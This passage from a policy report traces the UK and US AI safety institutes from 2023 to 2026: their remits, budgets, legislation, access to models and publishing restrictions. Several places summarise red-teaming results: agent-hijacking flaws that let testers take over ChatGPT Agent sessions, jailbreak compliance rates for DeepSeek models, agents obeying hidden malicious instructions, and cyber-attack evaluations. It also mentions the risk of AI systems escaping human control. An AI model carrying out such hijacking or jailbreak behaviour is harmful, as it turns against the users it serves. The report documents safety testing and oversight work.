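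Publishing all this suggests that the institute was not trying to hide its mistakes. Still, the institute itself discovered the incident, investigated it, decided what to publish and judged when testing could safely resume. It planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that had been the taskforce's partner when METR was called ARC Evals, and was agreeing the scope with METR. METR has the expertise, and there may be few alternatives, but the institute chose its own reviewer, whereas an airline does not choose who investigates its crashes.

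Parliament was a weak check over the same weeks. On 7 September, the day the government made a written statement on the incident (HCWS314), Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, about a different matter. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It had heard nothing definite until that week, and the date offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. Byrne asked again and sent a copy to the minister. The institute may simply have been busy with the crisis and a change of department.

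The Budget on 28 October included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* describes as a body to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The unit could become an outside check on the institute, but only if ministers let it examine the government's own tests.

### Losing and regaining American models

The institute had only just begun its repairs when it lost access to one of the models it most wanted to test. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the Lords that it was among a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says that the US government barred foreign nationals from using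 both models that same month, after officials found a way round their safeguards. It adds that Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models.

At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations and did not give it to the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the refusal on 9 September. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic was acting at the request of the US government. OpenAI was still cooperating at that point and had given the institute GPT-6 Astra before its launch. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed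 reports that both companies might keep new models from the institute.

Accounts differ on how firm the American instruction was. Bloomberg reported that the administration had told the two companies to withhold models until US authorities judged them secure, in a story carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Telegraph described a request, according to Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The distinction probably matters little to a company that depends on the administration's goodwill for permission to export.

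The British government said very little in public about the missing Anthropic model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about it in the Commons, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to reduce them. This reticence was existing practice. When an MP asked in January which companies were giving the institute their models before release, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give "a running commentary". There may be good commercial and security reasons for that policy, but it also means that parliament learns of a refusal from newspapers. The institute confirmed this refusal in a letter, writing that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

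On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would again be able to test the leading models before release. He credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles III, and the Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change himself. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reports. In November the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, which was better evidence that access had been restored.

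Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". That reliance also affects what the missing legislation could have achieved. A British law would most naturally have required companies to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, and so would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. Under a broader duty, the company would have faced conflicting demands from two governments and would very likely have obeyed its own. The September episode is therefore weaker support for a statute than it first appears. A statute would help more where a company wants British customers but would rather not have its models tested.

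### Money and staff

Published figures for the institute's budget range from £60 million to £240 million, mainly because they cover different periods. The £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, the government's multi-year budget plan, is a four-year total. In its research and development plans that October, DSIT (2025) split this into £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, and gave a figure of £66 million for 2025–26. The £100 million of April 2023 was for the original taskforce, which had a wider remit. If that money was meant to last five years, as Lawrence told peers, the institute's annual budget soon exceeded the £20 million a year this implies.

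| Financial year | Budget | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Part of the taskforce's initial £100 million | 10 frontier specialists in September 2023; 23 researchers by February 2024 |
| 2024–25 | No figure in the founding document, which promised to match this year's funding until the end of the decade | More than 30 researchers in May 2024 |
| 2025–26 | £66 million | No figure in DSIT's plans |
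| 2026–27 | £60 million planned | Over 100 experts in October 2026 |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year planned, before the £120 million announced in October 2026 | No figure in DSIT's plans |

*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) gives the latest staff figure. Like the earlier figures, it counts only technical staff, so the whole organisation is larger. DSIT warned that its budget figures were rounded plans and might not match its actual spending.

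The Spending Review settlement was a small cut, although it sounded like an increase. Four years at the 2025–26 level would have cost £264 million. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations", but if prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26. Meanwhile, testing was becoming more demanding, as the work on the Zero Energy range suggests.

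The government changed course on 24 October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. The Budget confirmed the sum four days later. The announcement gave no period for the money, although it did for some other items, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. The additional money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread over the three financial years from April 2027, or to £90 million if spread over four years including 2026–27. In either case, the institute would have far more than in 2025–26.

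The technology industry welcomed the increase. The sector's trade association, techUK, points out in *Budget Bytes* that it had asked for more money for the institute. Companies evidently find a well-funded tester useful, or at least preferable to a regulator. In September, before the increase, a Cabinet Office spokesperson had already called the institute the best-funded of its kind in the world.

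### The law in the autumn of 2026

Pressure for legislation grew during 2026, much of it from the government's own side. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked in the Commons in May whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She noted that the institute's work had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images. Her point was partly that the institute has no power to prevent such harm. By August, after several incidents involving AI agents, Narayan was still defending voluntary testing but would not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

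Four days later another MP, Alex Sobel, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI, roughly AI far more capable than people, as a first step towards international rules. It was a private member's bill, a type introduced by backbenchers that seldom passes without the government's help. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill, calling a ban the wrong approach, but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. This left open whether ministers would support the much smaller law that Labour had promised in 2024.

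The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) outlined the narrower measures on 12 October. Ministers would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords and is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They were considering how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and how to reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Infosecurity Magazine reported that there would be amendments, which is firmer than the government's wording.

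Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, criticised the package in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* for containing "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not to AI companies. The text supports her reading. A hospital that reports an attack helps the government respond, but it can't explain what the developer knew about the model beforehand. The package also gave UK AISI no right to see models and no legal basis of its own.

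Narayan promised in his speech that day to "legislate wherever necessary", but he opened by arguing for expertise. Early laws to protect children in mills had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them, and so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. He is right that a law achieves little without skilled people to enforce it. But an act of parliament also gave those inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's permission. UK AISI has no comparable right, although it has many more experts than the inspectorate had.

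## The United States from 2023 to 2025: an institute made by executive action

The United States also set up its institute without new legislation, but placed it inside an agency more than a century old. In the week of the Bletchley Park summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department would establish a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the federal measurement laboratory. It keeps official time, calibrates instruments and helps industries agree on technical standards, but it cannot regulate companies.

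The institute would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). It would also help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide testing environments where researchers could study new risks.

### The order, the statute and the secretary

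President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it without asking Congress. Biden's order gave the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. In the text published in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, the sections that assign this work name no institute, and NIST could have done it all in its existing laboratories. The text therefore supports a looser connection than the common claim that the order created the institute.

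The order also created a compulsory reporting scheme, run by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security rather than the institute. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, about ten times as many as most models then on the market had used. Developers had to describe their training plans, their security and the results of their own red-teaming, but the government gained no right to test the models itself. The bureau had still not finalised the rules in July 2024, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of an interview with Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director.

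NIST had authority to work on AI before the order. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a section on AI to the law governing NIST, according to Counsel Stack's notes to the federal code. That section directs NIST to support voluntary standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, including ways to test for bias. It gave NIST a legal basis for most of what the institute would do, but did not require NIST to create an institute.

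Raimondo's decision turned this work into an organisation with a name and a head, and a later secretary could undo that decision just as easily. In February 2024 she appointed Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped to write the order, as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

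### A remit in instalments

The institute had no statute of its own, so its remit developed through a series of documents. It published a strategic vision in May 2024. Two months later, Kelly described its work as testing, guidance and research, and admitted that the combination was unusual for a government body. She explained that even developers could not always say why their models behaved as they did, so guidance written without research would soon be wrong.

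By then the institute had published voluntary draft guidance on preventing the misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly, suggested that the guidance might work through customers, since a bank could ask a developer whether it followed the practices before offering its model to the bank's own clients. That gives developers some incentive to follow them, at least where the customer is large and knows what to ask.

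The institute needed companies' consent to test their models. On 29 August 2024, it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release. The institute and each company would also jointly research evaluation and ways to reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

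*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memorandums as not legally binding. NIST's announcement mentioned no minimum testing period and no duty to delay a release or fix what the testers found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Even so, the agreements quickly produced public results. In November and December 2024, the American and British institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

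Biden gave the institute its fullest remit on 24 October 2024, in a national security memorandum, which is a presidential directive to the agencies concerned with security. Unlike the order, the memorandum named the institute. It made the institute the government's primary point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing. The text, archived as AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), gave the institute several tasks:

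- Within 180 days, and if companies cooperated, it was to seek to test at least two frontier models before release. The tests would cover help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and the ability to carry out malicious acts autonomously.
- It was to issue guidance on managing risks and recommend benchmarks for general abilities such as reasoning and writing code.
- If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on recommendations.
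- At least once a year it was to report its findings to the president, including whether developers' countermeasures had worked.

Testing could also cover discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression "as appropriate". Other agencies had to send the institute their own evaluation results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. But the Department of Energy led on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency was to build capacity for classified cyber tests. In a fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House presented the institute as a place where companies could deal with technical experts, who would work with the security agencies.

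The memorandum called for an "enduring capability", but Biden signed it 12 days before a presidential election. The 180 days ran until April 2025 and the first annual report was due that July, so his successor would decide whether to keep these requirements.

### Ten million dollars from an existing budget

The institute had very little money for this work. In January 2024 two senators from each party, including Chuck Schumer, asked for $10 million to establish it, according to Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). Congress let NIST spend up to that amount on the institute but provided no extra money for it. Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024) showed that NIST's research funding fell that year from $890 million to $857 million, and that the $10 million had to come out of the $857 million. By comparison, Allen put the British institute's budget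 at about $65 million a year.

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), the administration requested an additional $47.7 million and 44 posts, on top of $35 million and 28 posts. Those figures covered NIST's wider AI programme as well as the institute, so the institute would have received only part of the money and posts. NIST forecast that with the increase it could evaluate three benchmarks on new test facilities in 2025 and 12 in 2029, and that without it there would be none in any year. An agency requesting money has little reason to predict that it can manage without it, but the forecast suggests that NIST expected to build little from its existing budget.

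Congress did not grant the increase, and in March 2025 it extended the previous year's arrangement, including the $10 million, until the end of September. In a letter to the appropriators, 24 organisations said that the accompanying cut of more than 10 per cent to NIST's overall budget was a major operational problem (Public Knowledge, 2025). Anthropic signed the letter, which meant it was asking Congress to fund the body that tested its models.

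The institute managed to hire some very good people. Paul Christiano, who had advised the British taskforce, became its head of safety. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Kelly said that the institute was also recruiting researchers from MIT and Stanford.

### Why a standards agency, and what it cost

Kelly defended the choice of NIST mainly on scientific grounds. Its researchers had won Nobel Prizes, and it had a long record of turning basic research into guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, already had users around the world. NIST also had experience bringing rivals together. In February 2024 it launched a consortium to support the institute, and by July the consortium had 280 members from companies, universities and civil society.

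She also saw the institute's lack of regulatory power as an advantage because it helped the institute adapt quickly in a changing field. She said companies were "eager to work with us" because a serious accident would damage the whole industry. This is plausible for companies that expect to pass, but less so for a developer that is behind schedule and suspects its model has a problem, which is when the public most needs a test.

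NIST, which housed the institute, also had buildings in poor condition. It cited an estimate from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, that about 63 per cent of its research facilities failed federal standards for building conditions. According to Szakal, NIST had a maintenance backlog of more than $1 billion, and its annual facilities funding had just fallen from $130 million to $88 million. An AI testing team doesn't need much laboratory space, but it had to compete for attention and money with repairs to buildings, some of which had leaking roofs.

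The institute's less visible weakness was that other agencies held the government's powers and information. The Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the compulsory reports, and the security agencies held the classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Kelly expected the bureaus to cooperate, and the memorandum required other agencies to share their evaluations. But the institute still depended on the goodwill of the companies and the rest of the government.

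### Why the institute outlived the order

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation withdrew Biden's instructions, including the compulsory reporting, but it did not repeal NIST's statute or reverse Raimondo's decision, so NIST kept its authority to work on AI and its institute. The president or the new commerce secretary could have closed the institute by a separate decision, but neither did. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were also separate from the order, although NIST had described them as building on it.

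This protection was weak. Three days later, Trump issued a second order directing his advisers to review every policy and action taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). The national security memorandum fell within that review because Biden had written it to carry out a section of the revoked order. The institute was also at risk, since NIST had always described it as supporting that order. It survived because the new administration chose to keep it, a choice made easier because the institute already existed.

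For several weeks it was unclear whether the administration would make that choice. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body. Kelly left on 5 February, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent leader. The institute's staff were left out of that month's AI summit in Paris.

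On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and concluded that this would leave the institute "gutted". Its figures do not quite establish that, because they included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff in two parts of a semiconductor programme but gave no number for the institute. The report also described only a plan, and its sources were unnamed. The institute still existed in June, so either the cuts were smaller than Axios expected or enough staff remained to carry on. The threat alone could have done damage, because researchers who can easily find work in industry tend to leave before cuts are final.

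### The centre's new instructions

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that the centre would stay inside the agency. Lutnick used the same authority that Raimondo had used. The table compares the tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* with those in the November 2023 announcement and the October 2024 memorandum.

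| Subject | Institute, 2023–24 | Centre, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Primary point of contact for testing, from October 2024 | Primary point of contact for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Access to models | Voluntary, before and after release | Voluntary agreements; no mention of timing | Kept, less specific |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Named | Named as examples of "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
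| Models acting autonomously | Named | Not named | Dropped from the list |
| Discrimination, privacy and free expression | Included "as appropriate" | Not named | Dropped |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Named | Not named | Dropped |
| Test environments for outside researchers | Named | Not named | Dropped |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | For safety, security and testing | Mainly for security | Kept, narrower |
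| Foreign models | Not named | Assess their abilities, their adoption, hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence | Added |
| Work abroad | Align testing with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation; seek American dominance of standards | Replaced |

The role of main contact point was not in the 2023 announcement, but it had appeared in Biden's memorandum eight months earlier, which Lutnick's wording closely follows. Lutnick also kept the institute's cooperation with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. He added work on foreign models and the task of defending American companies against foreign regulation, which is more like a trade ministry's job than a laboratory's.

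The omission of autonomy is harder to interpret. "Demonstrable" could mean that the centre should test for risks it can measure, as any good tester would. But it could also discourage work on dangers that are not yet visible, such as a model evading human control, and evaluators need to develop tests for such dangers before they appear. Lutnick's list of risks began with "such as", so the centre's leaders could still choose to study autonomy.

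Lutnick had less freedom over bias. He could leave it out of the centre's tasks, but the 2020 act still directed NIST to support standards for testing AI for bias, and only Congress could change the act.

Lutnick justified the changes by claiming that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had issued only voluntary guidance, so it had not legally limited anyone. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found the statement somewhat contradictory because Lutnick also promised in it to hold AI systems to national security standards.

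The White House added to the centre's tasks in July 2025 with America's AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 actions. The plan gave the centre the lead in working with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and in looking for weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems used in the American economy. It also asked the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions or censored their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. The centre would help federal agencies run their own evaluations and hold at least two meetings a year at which agencies and researchers could compare methods. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework.

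### A change of name or a change of purpose

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). His group wanted Congress to fund the centre, which gave him a reason to stress continuity. In July, Carvao (2025) instead saw a move from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public towards innovation, speed and international competition.

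The centre's dealings with American developers support Carson. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a person's behalf. By combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, they took control of a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The centre did this work under the 2024 agreements, whose drafters had hoped that access to developers' systems would lead to findings and quick repairs without legal compulsion. The work also continued research on agent hijacking that the institute had published in January 2025.

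The centre's largest publication of the year, a 30 September evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is better evidence for Carvao's view. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. These are ordinary security tests, and outsiders can check the DeepSeek results because anyone can download its models. But the centre also counted how often each model repeated misleading claims associated with the Chinese Communist Party, and Lutnick presented the whole evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Because the centre's instructions include American dominance, it has an interest in that conclusion,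 even when its measurements are sound.

The DeepSeek evaluation included scores on a long list of tests, whereas the account of ChatGPT Agent described flaws that OpenAI had already repaired. The joint evaluations of late 2024 had told the public much more about new American models. The centre does not appear to have published anything similar about a new American model in the second half of 2025, though it may have sent detailed findings to the companies and to other agencies. On this evidence, the testers' methods and their relations with developers changed little, but the purpose of publishing shifted from mostly telling Americans about the risks of American models, under the institute in 2024, to mostly telling them about the risks of Chinese models, under the centre a year later.

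## The United States in 2026: a testing centre loses control of its work

CAISI continued to test frontier models in 2026, but officials outside the centre increasingly decided who led it and what it could publish. By November some of its staff were reportedly answering to the White House, although the centre was still formally part of NIST. Many details come from reporters' anonymous sources, and the table separates these from the public record.

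| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20–23 April | Collin Burns leaves after four days as director | Unnamed sources, who disagree on details |
| 5 May | Testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | Public announcement |
| May | Commerce Department removes its web page on those agreements | Press report; no official explanation |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published text |
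| By 9 June | White House officials tell the centre to stop publishing assessments | Unnamed sources |
| Mid-June | Government restricts Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Restriction public; the centre's part in it mostly from unnamed sources |
| 20 July | Director Chris Fall resigns | Department spokesperson |
| 3 August | White House declares a voluntary testing framework final | Public statement; framework unpublished |
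| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna questions the commerce secretary | Published letter |
| 29 September | White House unveils an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with companies; the centre's new name follows | Public announcements |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Public announcement |
| 12 October | Report of a plan for three of the centre's officials to answer to the White House | Unnamed officials |
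| 8 November | Report that staff have been asked to answer to it informally | Two unnamed former officials |

### Two directors in three months

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's unnamed sources said he was removed because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose" and that the administration had designated it a supply chain risk.

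Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, also from unnamed sources. It says the Commerce Department was still bringing Burns on board when it chose Chris Fall instead, and it mentions no White House role. If the White House overruled Commerce, the department had lost the power to choose the head of its own centre, whereas if Commerce simply changed its mind, this was an untidy appointment. Later articles such as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeat the Post's version, but they cite the Post and so add little independent evidence.

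The reported objection was to one particular company, although there is a reasonable case against appointing anyone who has recently worked for a company the centre tests. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had himself once worked at OpenAI. Britain dealt with a comparable problem in 2023 by having Ian Hogarth sell his relevant shares.

Fall was a more conventional choice, having led the Department of Energy's Office of Science and been a senior adviser at Commerce. He resigned on 20 July, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. A department official indicated that his appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while continuing to run NIST. He was already considering candidates for permanent head, but the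 post was still unfilled in November.

### Agreements with five developers

In between, the centre gained wider access to models. Its agreements of 5 May with Google, Microsoft and xAI allowed it to test their models before release. The government had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre now had voluntary agreements with five large American developers.

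Later that month the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three new agreements. It did not explain why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article arguing for a stronger centre. The agreements apparently survived, since Reuters still listed Microsoft and xAI among the centre's partners in July. But outsiders now had to rely on press reports to learn what the companies had agreed to.

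The day before the May announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering some form of government clearance for new models. The executive order that came four weeks later gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, although the centre might have seemed the obvious choice.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Most of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is about defending computer networks. Section 3 covers frontier models.

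The opening clause gives three officials 60 days to set up a new system: the treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult several others, including the commerce secretary acting through NIST's director. The section gives NIST no other role and does not mention the centre.

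Paragraph (a) requires the officials to develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, defence officials. NIST is not named among those to be consulted.

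The phrase "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a given model crosses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official would set and apply the standard with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes independent checks by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI developers for money. But those centres work closely with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so the checks would be more independent of companies than of the government.

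The NSA has advantages as a tester. It knows a great deal about cyberattacks that it cannot share with civilian researchers, and developers cannot easily train a model to pass a test they have never seen. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

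Paragraph (b) requires the same officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early. These partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to fix weaknesses the model could exploit. The government has access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to those partners, subject to protections for confidential information and intellectual property.

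Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to trusted partners on 1 March. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access as early as 30 January. Because 30 days is a maximum, it can also wait until 26 February, or it can decline to give access. If the model falls below the cyber threshold, paragraph (b) provides no access, even if the model gives dangerous help with biology. Tests for that risk would still depend on the centre's own agreements. An earlier draft of the order reportedly set a 90-day window, but 30 days would still be much longer than the four days UK AISI had with the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

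Under paragraph (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using the section as a source of compulsory power, but not from using other laws. Within two weeks the Commerce Department had restricted two of Anthropic's models under export controls.

The order also left the centre's existing authority intact, because a general clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. NIST could therefore continue its own tests and agreements. But the order provided no new money, and it created a second testing system that overlapped with the first. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

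The White House announced on 3 August, two days after the deadline, that the voluntary framework was final. According to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start. Transformer had relayed reports in July that the centre would have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, and Reuters wrote in October that it had a role in the framework for testing models before deployment. Neither outlet explained what the centre would do or whether anyone had to act on its results. In October the Federation of American Scientists still found no established criteria for choosing trusted partners.

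### What the centre stopped publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the newspaper that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

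AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* exaggerated when it reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and rated its overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Six days later the centre and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. They updated it in August. The centre was still producing guidance in the autumn, such as a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, on which NIST has invited comments until 22 February 2027.

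The two assessments contain detailed findings about Chinese models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models reached 28.5 steps on average, but the report's text groups their results without identifying the best performers. So either the pause never covered Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them. Either way, the government gave Americans more detail about the dangers of Moonshot's latest model than about those of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

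Even the work on Chinese models seems to have narrowed. The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included a count of misleading Communist Party claims, but the main findings on GLM-5.2 did not.

The Journal linked the pause to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears are a good reason to withhold methods, and perhaps some results, but a less convincing one to withhold whole assessments. UK AISI's report on the Zero Energy range, for example, disclosed success rates, times and costs without publishing a guide to the attack.

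The first objection from Congress came from a Republican, two months before the August questions that AP describes. Budd (2026), a senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that researchers and companies build on open findings, and that the centre's reports had shown American businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models. OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had publicly called for a stronger centre earlier that month.

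### Mythos and Fable: a test with little influence

The decision to restrict Anthropic's models shows how little power the centre had. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, which used it to look for security weaknesses. In the second week of June, it released a public version with more safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then reported something about Fable 5 that alarmed the White House, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The ban on foreign users followed, and Anthropic took the models offline, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

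Anthropic argued that other models, including some open-source ones, could do what the Amazon researchers had found Fable 5 could do. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the Amazon report thought the government had overreacted. A testing institute could help settle the question by giving Fable 5 and its rivals the same tasks under the same conditions and comparing how often each succeeded. A large difference would support restricting Fable 5 alone, while a small one would suggest that blocking it would do little to stop attackers.

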